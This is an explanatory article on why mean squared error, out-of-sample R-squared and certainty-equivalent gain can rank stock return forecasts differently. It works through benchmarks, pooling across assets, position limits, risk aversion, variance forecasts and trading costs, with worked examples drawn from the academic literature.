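# Why Mean Squared Error, R-Squared and Certainty-Equivalent Gain Rank Return Forecasts Differently

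## How return forecasts are made and scored

A return forecast is a numerical prediction of how much an asset will earn over a coming period, such as the next month. Researchers score these forecasts in two ways. They can measure the errors, which are the gaps between the forecasts and the returns that followed. Or they can simulate an investor who holds more of the asset when the forecast is high and less when it is low, and measure how well that investor does. Often, the model that scores best by one method does not score best by the other.

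Two results in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) show that a forecast with smaller errors can be worse for an investor. Welch and Goyal forecast the US stock market month by month from one variable at a time and compared each model with the plain average of past returns. Forecasts from the dividend-price ratio (a year's dividends relative to share prices) had slightly smaller errors than the plain average, once zero replaced any negative forecast. Forecasts from net equity issuance (the shares that listed companies issue on balance, relative to the value of the market) had very slightly larger errors. Yet trading on the dividend-price ratio would have left an investor worse off than trading on the plain average, by the equivalent of a riskless 0.10% a month, while trading on net issuance would have left the investor better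 off by about 0.015% a month.

The 0.015% gain is tiny, and Welch and Goyal thought trading costs would probably have wiped it out. It also depends on the investor's risk aversion, written γ, which sets how much expected return someone gives up to avoid variance. Welch and Goyal used a γ of 3. At a γ of 7.48, the level at which an investor would have been indifferent between stocks and Treasury bills, trading on net issuance produced a loss by the same welfare measure, and trading on the dividend-price ratio might have broken even.

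### The predictive regression

Forecasters nearly always predict an asset's excess return, which is its return minus the risk-free interest rate over the same period. If stocks return 1.2% in a month and Treasury bills return 0.3%, the excess return on stocks is 0.9%. An investor choosing between stocks and bills needs to forecast only this difference. Researchers call the excess return on the stock market as a whole the equity premium.

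The standard model is a straight line:

r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + e(t+1)

Here r(t+1) is the excess return from date t to date t+1, x(t) is a predictor whose value the forecaster knows at date t, and e(t+1) is the unpredictable part of the return. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimize the sum of squared errors over the available data. If b is zero, the predictor is useless and the best forecast is the same constant every month.

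Candidates for x include valuation ratios, interest rates and the spreads between them, inflation and share issuance. *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium* (Neely, Rapach and colleagues, 2013) added the kind of trading rules practitioners use, such as whether the average price over the last two months is above the average over the last twelve. Machine-learning models replace the straight line with a more flexible function and often use many predictors at once, but they still produce one forecast per period, so the same scores apply.

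### Scoring out of sample

A regression fitted to the whole history is estimated from the same returns it is meant to explain. An out-of-sample test scores the model only on periods whose data were not used to fit or choose it, as when a forecaster works in real time.

Ødegaard's lecture notes *Forecasting the Equity Premium* (2021) reproduce Welch and Goyal's annual test in a couple of dozen lines of code. The test starts with the first 20 years of data, pairs each year's excess return with the previous year's value of the predictor, and fits a and b. It then puts the latest value of the predictor into the fitted line to forecast the return for year 21. Once that year's return is known, the test records the squared error of this forecast and of a second forecast equal to the average return over the first 20 years. It then adds year 21 to the data, re-estimates the line and the average, and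 forecasts year 22.

This is an expanding window, since each fit uses more data than the last. A rolling window drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one, so that every fit uses, say, the latest 20 years. It adapts faster if the relation between predictor and return drifts, but it has fewer observations, which makes the estimates of a and b noisier.

A model's mean squared error (MSE) is the average of its squared forecast errors. The out-of-sample R-squared is one minus the ratio of the model's MSE to the benchmark forecast's MSE, so it is positive when the model's MSE is lower than the benchmark's and negative when it is higher.

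Future data can leak into an out-of-sample test unnoticed. One well-known predictor is built from the long-run relation between consumption, wealth and income, which its inventors estimated on the full sample before running their forecasts. Welch and Goyal found that this version had an out-of-sample R-squared of 16.78% on annual data, but −4.33% when they re-estimated the relation at each date using only past data. Both figures are adjusted for the number of coefficients. They also conceded that their own tests were not truly out-of-sample, because their predictors came from published articles and had been discovered in much of the same data.

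### Why a monthly R-squared of 1% is large

Monthly stock returns are mostly noise. Neely and colleagues report an average equity premium of 0.47% a month from the end of 1950 to the end of 2011, with a standard deviation of 4.26%, about nine times the average.

Suppose a model explains 1% of the variance of such returns. The standard deviation of its forecasts is then a tenth of that of the returns (the square root of 1%), or about 0.43 percentage points. The expected reward for holding stocks therefore usually ranges from roughly zero to 0.9% a month, which is twice its average. But the typical error falls only from 4.26% to 4.24%, so the model's predictive ability is hard to see from the errors alone.

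Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, judge the size of an R-squared by comparing it with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. For US stocks since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. One of their better predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 shows that an investor using the forecasts could raise a portfolio's average excess return by 36%. An R-squared of 1% would raise it by more than four-fifths. Some of that extra return compensates the investor for extra risk, so these figures overstate the benefit, but their size explains why researchers argue over tenths of a percent of R-squared.

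The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt regressions with large R-squared values, which Campbell and Thompson remark would be "too profitable to believe". Neely and colleagues tried 28 predictors one at a time, and even in-sample the best reached an R-squared of 1.03%.

### The historical average as benchmark

The usual benchmark forecast is the historical average, the mean of all excess returns up to the date of the forecast. The predictive regression gives this same forecast when b is zero, so beating the benchmark means that including x improved the forecast.

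That sounds like a low bar, and it isn't. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, work out why in a simple setting with stable coefficients and constant variance. Every coefficient that a forecaster has to estimate from t months of data adds roughly 1/t of the return variance to the expected squared error. The historical average needs one coefficient and the regression needs two. On average, then,

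out-of-sample R-squared ≈ true R-squared − 1/t

After 20 years of monthly data, 1/t is 1/240, or 0.42%, and after 500 months it is still 0.20%. Guo and Wachter estimate that 46 published predictors have an average true R-squared of about 0.14%, based on the predictors' statistical strength. Because 0.14% is below 1/t even after 500 months, a predictor of that strength should be expected to lose to the historical average, even if it is genuine and completely stable.

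Welch and Goyal's study made this benchmark standard. Earlier articles had used different variables, periods and methods, and had left most readers with the impression that prediction worked. Welch and Goyal ran the same tests on the prominent predictors, using annual data from as early as 1872 and monthly data from 1927, both through 2005. They varied the date at which forecasting began, and simulated histories with no predictability to judge which results could be luck.

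On annual data, 12 models were not statistically significant even in-sample. Of the five that were, only one, the share of equity in all new corporate issues, also beat the historical average out-of-sample by a significant margin. A regression that used all the predictors together had an in-sample R-squared of 13.81% and an out-of-sample R-squared of −139.03%, a clear case of overfitting. Many of the apparent successes came from the oil-shock recession of 1973–75, and no annual model had done well in the three decades after it. Welch and Goyal concluded that the models were unstable, and that an investor who assumed the premium would equal its historical average would have done just as well.

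Campbell and Thompson replied in the same issue of the *Review of Financial Studies*. They restricted the regression to keep it from producing forecasts that no sensible investor would act on. They set the estimated b to zero if its sign contradicted theory, and set the forecast premium to zero if it was negative. With these restrictions, most of their predictors beat the historical average by small margins.

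Later evidence on forecast accuracy has mostly supported Welch and Goyal's findings. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, added 29 variables from papers published after the original study and extended the data to 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample.

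Guo and Wachter got a different result when they measured profits. They built a portfolio on each of the 46 predictors from that update, using the predictor's level and the direction in which it had worked so far, but no numerical return forecast. These portfolios earned an average alpha of 0.16% a month. Alpha is the part of a strategy's average return not explained by its exposure to named benchmarks, in this case the stock market. Across predictors, the correlation between alpha and out-of-sample R-squared was only 0.2 to 0.3. The alphas became statistically insignificant after the predictors were published, so the results are better evidence about how the two scores relate than about whether investors can still earn these profits.

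### From forecast to position

To score a forecast by what an investor gains from it, one needs a portfolio rule, a formula that turns forecasts into a position. The usual rule belongs to a mean-variance investor, who likes expected return and dislikes variance. The share of wealth to hold in stocks, with the rest in Treasury bills, is

w = return forecast / (γ × variance forecast)

If the forecast excess return is 0.5% a month, the forecast volatility (standard deviation) is 4.5% a month and γ is 3, the investor puts about 82% of wealth in stocks. The variance forecast is 0.045 squared, or 0.002025. Multiplying it by γ gives 0.006075, and dividing the forecast return of 0.005 by 0.006075 gives 0.82.

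So the position depends on forecasts of both return and variance, and the model under test usually supplies only the return forecast. Campbell and Thompson estimated the variance from the past five years of monthly returns. They also barred their investor from selling stocks short or borrowing more than half of wealth to buy them, which keeps w between 0 and 150%. The table applies those limits to a few other cases with γ = 3.

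| Return forecast, per month | Volatility forecast, per month | Weight from the formula | Weight after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 6.0% | 46% | 46% |
| 1.0% | 4.5% | 165% | 150% |
| 3.0% | 4.5% | 494% | 150% |
| −0.5% | 4.5% | −82% | 0% |

If the return forecast stays the same, a rise in forecast volatility from 4.5% to 6% cuts the position almost in half but does not change the return forecast's MSE. Because of the position limits, return forecasts of 1% and 3% lead to the same position and so to the same profit or loss, although their squared errors will be far apart.

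Applying the rule over the test period produces a series of portfolio returns, commonly summarized by the Sharpe ratio or the certainty-equivalent return. The Sharpe ratio stays the same if the investor multiplies every position by the same number. The certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return the investor would accept in place of the risky strategy. The certainty-equivalent gain is the strategy's certainty-equivalent return minus that of trading on the historical average. The 0.10% loss and the 0.015% gain in the opening example are measured this way.

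The portfolio rule also partly explains that example. The net-issuance model's optimistic forecasts kept its investor at the 150% limit in 57% of months. Welch and Goyal point out that at a γ of 3, some certainty-equivalent gains arise simply because a strategy held more stocks in a century when stocks did well. The dividend-price model had forecast a negative premium since January 1992, which kept its investor entirely in Treasury bills through the bull market of the late 1990s.

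## Mean squared error and R-squared

Suppose a test covers N months, with r(t) the excess return in month t and f(t) the model's forecast of it. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) · Σ [r(t) − f(t)]²

The result is in squared units, which makes it hard to read. For a stock index with a volatility of 4.5% a month it comes to about 20 if returns are in percent and about 0.002 if they are decimals. For a volatile single stock it will be many times larger, however good the forecasts. Out-of-sample R-squared gets rid of the units:

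R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(benchmark)

The denominator of R² is the same for all models evaluated over the same months against the same benchmark, so R² falls linearly as MSE rises. With a benchmark MSE of 20, cutting a model's MSE by 0.2 always adds one percentage point of R². The two scores therefore always rank the models in the same order. If they seem to disagree, something besides the model has changed, such as the months or the benchmark.

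### The choice of benchmark

In a market with a mean excess return of 0.6% a month and a volatility of 4.5%, a forecaster who knows only the true mean predicts 0.6% every month and has an expected MSE of 4.5², or 20.25. A forecast of zero adds the squared error in the mean, so its MSE is 20.25 + 0.6², or 20.61. The constant 0.6% forecast therefore has an R² of 1 − 20.25/20.61, or about 1.7%, against the zero forecast, and an R² of zero against the mean. A monthly R² of 1.7% would be exceptional for a model that timed the market, but the constant forecast has it without any timing.

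Within one study, changing the benchmark changes every model's R-squared but not the models' ranking. Comparing R-squared values across studies that use different benchmarks can be very misleading. On these returns, a model with an MSE of 20.15 scores 0.5% against the mean, while the constant forecast scores 1.7% against zero, even though the model is more accurate.

For a market index, then, the historical average is harder to beat than zero. For single stocks it is usually the other way round, because a single stock's average return is so hard to estimate. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R2*, show that a mean estimated from n observations has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the variance. A forecast of zero avoids that estimation penalty, but its expected error includes the square of the true mean. The historical average beats zero only if

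n > (volatility / mean)²

For the market above, that takes 56 months. For a stock with a mean of 0.8% and a volatility of 15% a month, it takes 352 months, or more than 29 years. If the stock has only five years of history, a forecast of zero has an R-squared of about 1.4% relative to the stock's historical average.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) made this argument in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, which compared regressions, decision trees and neural networks on monthly returns of individual US stocks. They considered the historical average a sensible benchmark for an index but a flawed one for single stocks, and used zero instead. They report that using each stock's historical average would have raised the monthly R² of every method by about three percentage points. Their best neural network had an R² of 0.40% against the zero benchmark, so its R² would have been roughly eight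 times as high.

Later studies have tended to choose the benchmark by asset. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), which tests large pretrained forecasting models on daily stock returns, uses zero, following Gu, Kelly and Xiu. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) forecasts the market as a whole and keeps the historical average. In *Cross-sectional expected returns*, Han, He and colleagues (2024) extended R² to the cross-section to measure whether a model can distinguish between stocks, using a naive benchmark that ignores all firm characteristics.

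Even "the historical average" doesn't specify how much history to average. Campbell and Thompson used every return back to 1871, although many of their predictors started decades later. This favors the benchmark, which they argued was appropriate because a real investor would also have had the long return history. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) instead averages only over the rolling window on which the model trains. A short window weakens the benchmark. With a 12-month window, the benchmark's expected MSE is a twelfth above the variance of returns, and in the market described above, a forecast of zero would have an R-squared of 6% against it.

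### Pooling across assets

Evaluating forecasts for more than one asset requires choosing how to combine the errors. Suppose the return variance is 1 for asset 1 and 100 for asset 2, and the benchmark's MSE equals the variance for each asset. Model A's MSE is 5% higher than the benchmark's on asset 1 and 2% lower on asset 2. Model B's MSE is 10% lower than the benchmark's on asset 1 and the same on asset 2.

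| | MSE, asset 1 | MSE, asset 2 | Sum | Pooled R² | Average of the two R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.00 | 100 | 101.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Model A | 1.05 | 98 | 99.05 | 1.9% | −1.5% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 100 | 100.90 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Model A has the lower pooled error, but Model B has the higher average R². Pooled R² is also an average of the assets' R² values, except that it weights each asset by its benchmark MSE. Asset 2 has 99% of the weight here, so B's accuracy on asset 1 barely affects its pooled R². In a panel of real stocks, the most volatile companies dominate a pooled score in the same way.

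Averaging has the opposite weakness, because one asset or period in which the benchmark happened to make almost no error can dominate the average. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, found an example in psychology data. Another team had analyzed a simple experiment run at 15 laboratories. For each laboratory, they fitted a line to nine-tenths of the answers, computed R² on the remaining tenth, repeated this for every tenth and averaged the ten scores. In one of these small test sets the R² was −8.077, although the fitted line was nearly the same as in another set, where the R² was 0.019. The 11 answers in the first set were nearly all identical, so their mean fitted them almost perfectly and any other forecast scored very badly by comparison. When Simmons pooled the errors instead of averaging the scores, the median R² across laboratories rose from −0.128 to −0.031.

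A user can also make this decision by accident. If the data is a table with one column per asset, the Python function *r2_score* from scikit-learn computes an R² for each column and by default returns their unweighted average. If the same numbers are stacked in one long column, it computes a single pooled R². The layout of the data could therefore change whether Model A or Model B ranks higher.

Published studies of returns differ here too. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* pools all stocks within a calendar year and then weights each year equally, so a turbulent year counts no more than a calm one. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) computes R² separately for each stock in the S&P 500, using foreign signals as predictors. In an average quarter, gradient-boosted trees had a positive R² for 35.8% of the stocks and neural networks for 7.7%, and the median was negative for every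 method. At least one of four methods had a positive R² for 56.2% of the stocks, but that figure is hard to interpret because each stock has four chances at a positive result and the best method is chosen afterwards. *Out-of-Sample Performance of Factor Return Predictors* reports both kinds of summary for 92 factors (portfolios built on a shared trait, such as low valuation). The median R² across factors was negative for eight of its nine predictors.

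### Other statistics called R-squared

In-sample R² compares a model with the mean of the data used to fit it. For a least-squares regression with an intercept, R² lies between 0 and 1, since setting all the slopes to zero would match the mean. Adding a predictor never lowers R², so it favors the larger of two nested models even if the extra predictors are noise.

Adjusted R² tries to correct for this. As Lightning AI's *R2 Score* documentation gives it, with n observations and k predictors,

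adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

The penalty depends on the number of predictors, k, so adjusted R² can rank models differently from MSE even on the same sample. With 240 months of data, a ten-predictor model with an R² of 2% has an adjusted R² of −2.3%, while a one-predictor model with an R² of 1% has one of 0.6%.

Some software reports the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes as R². The two are equal in-sample for a least-squares regression. Out of sample, the squared correlation can be badly wrong because squaring removes the sign, so a model whose forecasts were reliably backwards would appear to have skill. Simmons points out that caret, a popular package for the programming language R, uses this definition when it cross-validates, and so never shows a negative score.

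Scikit-learn's default R² can be negative, but its benchmark is the mean of the outcomes in the test sample. As Simmons points out, this benchmark uses the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster could have known in advance. No other constant has a smaller squared error on those outcomes, so switching the benchmark from a constant historical forecast to the test mean cannot raise a model's R². Suppose the historical average is 0.6% but returns in the test period average 1.0%, with a volatility of 4.5%. The default then gives the historical average itself an R² of −0.8%.

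The handicap grows as the test gets shorter. On m independent returns, even a forecaster who knew the true mean should expect an R² of about −1/(m − 1), which is −0.8% for ten years of monthly data and −9% for one year. Simmons saw the same effect at the laboratory with the worst average score, where R² rose from −0.881 on test sets of 11 or 12 answers to 0.027 on test sets of 33 or 34, even though the larger test sets left less data for training the model.

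Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, used both definitions to forecast companies' investment and economic indicators. The preferred model's R² was 0.047 higher than its rival's with the test mean in the denominator and 0.067 higher with the training mean. Roshka rightly says that a shared denominator cannot change which model wins. But using the training mean can only make the denominator larger and the gain smaller, and the reported gain is larger, so the two calculations must also differ in some other way.

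### Different samples and different targets

Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same observations. This condition is easy to violate with company data, because some models cannot handle missing values and skip the observations that contain them. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count an observation only if every model in the comparison has forecast it. When a competitor covers fewer items, they rescore all the models on its smaller sample, and they compare scores only within the same sample.

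R² also depends on how the forecaster expresses the target. Johnson and colleagues note that a forecast of an account's level and the implied forecast of its change have the same errors, because the starting level cancels. The two forecasts therefore have the same MSE, but R² is higher for the level because levels vary far more than changes do. They consider an R² of 20–40% strong for changes several years ahead, while for levels people expect 90% or more. Stock prices are an extreme example. Over a long sample, forecasting that next month's index level will equal this month's gives an R² close to 100% for the level and roughly zero for the return.

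Campbell and Thompson found a smaller effect of this kind when they compared simple returns with log returns. The volatile markets of the 1920s and 1930s pulled down average log returns more than average simple returns, so forecasts of log returns tended to be too low in later decades. Their performance relative to the historical average hardly changed, because the historical average also gave forecasts that were too low.

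Many machine-learning studies divide each return by a recent estimate of its volatility before fitting the model, as *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* does. Because volatility varies over time, this changes each month's weight in the MSE, so a model can beat the benchmark on standardized returns but lose to it on raw returns. If volatility were constant, the division would multiply the model's and the benchmark's MSEs by the same factor and leave R² unchanged.

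### Bias, scale and correlation

A bad MSE can come from three quite different faults. Write s(f) and s(r) for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the returns over the test sample, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then

MSE = (mean forecast − mean return)² + [s(f) − ρ·s(r)]² + (1 − ρ²)·s(r)²

The opening term is bias, the cost of forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The middle term is the cost of wrong scale, meaning forecasts that swing too much or too little for the information they contain. What remains is the part of returns that no rescaling of the forecasts could explain. Dividing by the variance of returns gives the R² against the test mean:

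R² = ρ² − [s(f)/s(r) − ρ]² − (bias/s(r))²

The squared correlation is the R² the model would have if its forecasts were unbiased and perfectly scaled. In the table, all forecasts are unbiased and have a correlation of 0.1 with returns, and return volatility is 4.5%.

| Standard deviation of forecasts | Squared correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225% | 1% | 0.75% |
| 0.45% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.90% | 1% | 0% |
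| 1.35% | 1% | −3% |
| 4.50% | 1% | −80% |

Doubling the forecast's swings from their ideal 0.45% reduces R² from 1% to zero, while halving them reduces it by only a quarter, so it is safer to make the swings too small than too large. A bias of 0.45 percentage points would also reduce R² to zero.

MSE can therefore rank the less informative of two models higher. A well-scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.05 has an R² of 0.25%, while a forecast with a correlation of 0.10 but swings twice as large as they should be has an R² of zero. Halving the second forecast's swings would make it clearly better by MSE, but the two original MSE figures don't show this.

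### What squared error rewards

For any forecast f, given what is known at the time,

expected squared error = variance of r + (f − expected r)²

The forecaster cannot affect the variance, so the conditional mean, f = expected r, minimizes MSE. The conditional median minimizes mean absolute error, and for skewed returns the mean and median can have opposite signs. Take a stock that loses 2% in nine months out of ten and gains 28% in the tenth. Its mean return is 1% and its median is −2%. Forecasting 1% gives a lower MSE than forecasting −2% (81 against 90) but a higher mean absolute error (5.4 against 3.0).

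*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore asks users of forecasts to name the scoring rule, or the quantity they want, before anyone makes a forecast. It also shows that squared error is not the only score that rewards the mean. Every score with this property has the form

φ(r) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(r − f)

where φ is a convex function, and mathematicians call such a score a Bregman function. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. All of these scores agree that the true conditional mean is best, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

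This matters for models trained on some other objective. Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, learns a probability for each range of outcomes, so *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* averages many sampled outcomes to get the mean before computing squared errors. Johnson and colleagues convert the output of a later version, Chronos-2, to a mean for squared error and to a median for absolute error. They rank models mainly by squared error because a valuation adds up expected cash flows, and the sum of medians is generally not the median of the sum. A mean-variance investor also needs the mean, because the numerator of the portfolio rule is the expected excess return. Given a median forecast of −2%, that investor would sell a stock that earns 1% a month on average.

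## Certainty-equivalent gain

A low squared error doesn't tell an investor how much money the forecasts are worth. The certainty-equivalent return does, at least for an investor whose preferences are known. For a mean-variance investor it is

certainty-equivalent return = mean portfolio return − (γ/2) × variance of portfolio return

The portfolio return is the return on all of the investor's wealth, including both stocks and Treasury bills. An investor who chooses the stock weight that maximizes the expected value of this expression follows the portfolio rule, so the score and the rule reflect the same preferences.

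Suppose γ is 3. Trading on a model gives an average return of 0.80% a month with a volatility of 4.0%, and trading on the historical average gives 0.75% with a volatility of 4.2%. The certainty-equivalent returns are 0.0080 − 1.5 × 0.040² = 0.56% and 0.0075 − 1.5 × 0.042² = 0.485%. The certainty-equivalent gain is the difference, 0.075% a month or about 0.9% a year. Two-thirds of it comes from the higher average return and one-third from the lower variance.

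The gain is also the highest yearly fee worth paying for the model's forecasts. A fixed fee lowers the mean return by the amount of the fee and leaves the variance unchanged, so an investor paying 0.9% a year for the forecasts would do as well as one using the historical average for free. McCracken and Valente (2018), in *Asymptotic Inference for Performance Fees and the Predictability of Asset Returns*, define the economic value of a predictive model as this fee.

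The benefit of a forecast can vary widely around the average fee. Neely, Rapach and colleagues (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, put the fee for forecasts based on the dividend yield at 1.82% a year from 1960 to 2008, for an investor with a γ of 5. The fee was 13.02% a year in recessions, which made up 15% of the months. It was −0.17% in expansions, so the investor would have gained nothing from the forecasts during most of the period.

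### What a signal should be worth

Campbell and Thompson derive what an investor can earn from forecasts with a given R². They write the excess return as

r(t+1) = μ + x(t) + e(t+1)

where μ is the average excess return, x(t) is a signal with a mean of zero, and e(t+1) is unpredictable. R² is the signal's share of the variance, var(x) / [var(x) + var(e)].

An investor who cannot see the signal holds the same position every month:

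w = μ / (γ · [var(x) + var(e)])

Multiplying by μ gives this investor's average excess return, μ² / (γ · [var(x) + var(e)]), which is S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio of stocks.

An investor who sees the signal holds

w(t) = [μ + x(t)] / (γ · var(e))

The variance in the denominator is smaller because this investor expects the movements in x, so they no longer count as risk. The expected excess return on the portfolio is w(t) times μ + x(t), which is proportional to the square of μ + x(t). The average of that square is μ² + var(x). Variation in the signal therefore raises the average return even though the signal itself averages zero, because the investor holds more stock when stocks have more to offer. The average excess return comes to

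(1/γ) · (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

and subtracting S²/γ leaves the extra return from seeing the signal:

extra return = (1/γ) · [R² / (1 − R²)] · (1 + S²)

In monthly data, R² and S² are both small, so the extra return is close to R²/γ. Dividing it by S²/γ gives the proportional increase, R²/S², which is the earlier comparison with the squared Sharpe ratio. With an R² of 0.43% and an S² of 1.2%, the return rises by 36%. That is about 5.2 percentage points a year for an investor with γ = 1 and 1.7 for one with γ = 3.

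Campbell and Thompson's formulas imply that exactly half of the extra return is payment for extra risk. If m is the expected excess return and v its variance, an investor who follows the portfolio rule expects to earn m²/(γv) and suffers a variance penalty of m²/(2γv). This is true with or without the signal. At a γ of 3, in percent a year:

| | Average excess return | Variance penalty | Certainty-equivalent return above bills |
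|---|---|---|---|
| Without the signal | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With the signal | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Difference | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The calculation uses the risk the investor sees each month. Studies usually use the variance of portfolio returns over the whole test, which also includes variation from changes in expected return. Using that variance here would lower the gain by only about 0.05 percentage points.

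For a γ of 3, the gain in percent a year is about twice the monthly R² in percent. In this setting the forecasts affect the gain only through R², so the gain and MSE would rank models in the same order.

Real tests can land a long way from the approximation. One of Campbell and Thompson's forecasts skips the regression and uses the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price directly as the expected return. They report its monthly R² and its certainty-equivalent gain at a γ of 3 for three periods:

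| Period | R² | Gain implied by the formula, per year | Reported gain, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1956 | 1.33% | 2.7% | 1.89% |
| 1956–1980 | 0.51% | 1.0% | −0.04% |
| 1980–2005 | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.46% |

Relative to the historical average, the forecast was much more accurate in the middle period than in the last one, yet it was worth less. Some of this is probably luck, since 25 years is a short time for a strategy this volatile. But the reported gains also depend on several assumptions that the formula leaves out.

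### Risk aversion and position limits

Without position limits, the choice of γ doesn't change how models rank, because doubling it halves every position and, in the formula, every model's gain. But it does make gains hard to compare across studies that use different values of γ. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) cites estimates of risk aversion from 0.2 to 10, so the same forecasts could be worth fifty times as much to the least risk-averse investor as to the most.

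Position limits change this. The next table compares the gain with and without Campbell and Thompson's limits of 0 and 150% on the stock weight. It keeps their Sharpe ratio and R², and assumes a volatility of 4.5% a month, a normally distributed signal and a correct variance forecast.

| γ | Gain without limits, per year | Gain with limits, per year | Months at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62% | 0.40% | 78% |
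| 2 | 1.31% | 0.97% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 0.84% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.52% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.26% | 5% |

With limits, the investor with a γ of 1 gains less than the one with a γ of 5. The investor with a γ of 1 would like to hold 240% in stocks even without a signal, so the limit holds the benchmark strategy at 150% every month and the model's strategy there in most months. When both strategies hold the same position, the better forecast adds nothing. Campbell and Thompson think their own results would have been larger with looser limits, for the same reason.

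Limits on portfolio weights also reduce the penalty for bad forecasts. Suppose stocks have an expected excess return of 0.5% a month and a model forecasts −5%. At a γ of 3, an investor following the portfolio rule would sell short more than eight times their wealth, which is as bad as losing about 25% a month for certain. An investor who cannot sell short would just hold Treasury bills and give up about 0.2% a month. The squared error is the same in both cases. A model that occasionally makes extreme forecasts can therefore have a very poor MSE and a respectable certainty-equivalent gain, mainly because a limit that is not part of the model prevents large losses.

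### The variance forecast

Campbell and Thompson estimated the variance from a rolling five-year window, but they got similar results using all the available history in an earlier draft.

An error in the variance forecast changes the size of every position. If an investor holds c times the ideal position, the certainty-equivalent return above bills is 2c − c² times the best attainable. A volatility forecast that is 20% too low makes positions 56% too large and loses 32% of the benefit, while one that is 20% too high makes positions 31% too small and loses 9%. If the forecast variance is half the true variance, c is 2 and the benefit disappears.

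When both strategies use the same wrong variance forecast, their certainty-equivalent returns above bills shrink in the same proportion, and so does the gain. The ranking of models can still change if the errors vary over time, because a model loses more if its large positions fall in months when the variance forecast is too low. Campbell and Thompson mention that this can happen if the predictor forecasts variance as well as return.

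The rolling window also changes positions when the return forecast stays the same. Neely and colleagues found that even the investor who used the historical average held less stock around recessions, mainly because the five-year volatility estimate had risen. They gave every investor the same variance forecast, so positions differed only because of the return forecasts. If a model uses its own variance forecast, its gain may come from that forecast rather than from its return forecast.

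### Horizon and rare losses

Campbell and Thompson repeated their calculation for investors who forecast a year ahead. The R² of the smoothed earnings-price ratio rises from 0.43% for monthly forecasts to 7.9% for annual ones, while the extra return at a γ of 3 rises only from 1.7% to 3.2% a year. The return rises proportionally less because a monthly investor uses the forecasts twelve times a year. An annual R² therefore has to be about twelve times the monthly one, here 5.2%, to be worth the same.

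The reported gains are less favorable to the longer horizon, and neither frequency was better in all three periods. With the ratio itself as the forecast, the annual version gained 1.42%, 0.44% and 0.81% a year, against 1.89%, −0.04% and 0.46% for the monthly version. Cederburg, Johnson and O’Doherty (2023), in *On the Economic Significance of Stock Return Predictability*, studied 26 predictors and concluded that the horizon and changing volatility are both critical to a predictor's economic value, because they affect what an investor learns about predictability and how the investor trades.

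The mean-variance formula can also be too forgiving of rare disasters. A common alternative is power utility, which assumes that an investor's satisfaction from final wealth W is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for a γ other than 1. If R(t) is the portfolio return, the certainty-equivalent return over T months becomes

{ (1/T) · Σ [1 + R(t)]^(1−γ) }^(1/(1−γ)) − 1

The mean-variance and power-utility versions give similar answers for ordinary monthly stock returns. Campbell and Thompson point out that power utility leads to an analogous portfolio rule if returns are lognormal and the investor can trade continuously. But the two versions disagree about a strategy that earns 1% in 119 months and loses 40% in one. At a γ of 5, its certainty-equivalent return is 0.31% a month under mean-variance utility, which makes it better than cash, and −0.43% under power utility, which makes it worse.

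The difference matters most without position limits. An investor with 494% of wealth in stocks, as in an earlier example, is ruined if stocks fall by just over 20%. Power utility treats ruin as infinitely bad when γ is above 1, but mean-variance utility gives it a finite score that a few good months could offset.

### Trading costs

The gains so far are gross of trading costs. If an investor pays a cost c on each dollar traded, then

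net gain ≈ gross gain − c × (the model's yearly turnover − the benchmark's yearly turnover)

where turnover is the amount traded as a share of wealth. Setting the net gain to zero gives the break-even cost, which is the gross gain divided by the extra turnover.

Two signals with identical R² can have very different break-even costs. Take the signal from the table on position limits, with a γ of 3, no limits and a gross gain of 0.87% a year. If it moves slowly, with a correlation of 0.98 between one month and the next, the investor trades about 8% of wealth a month, or 93% a year, to follow it. The break-even cost is then about 0.9%. If the signal is unrelated from month to month, the investor trades 55% of wealth a month and the break-even cost falls to 0.13%. At a cost of 0.25%, the slow signal still has a net gain of 0.64% a year and the fast one loses 0.78%. (These figures ignore the small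 trades that every investor makes to restore a fixed weight after prices move.)

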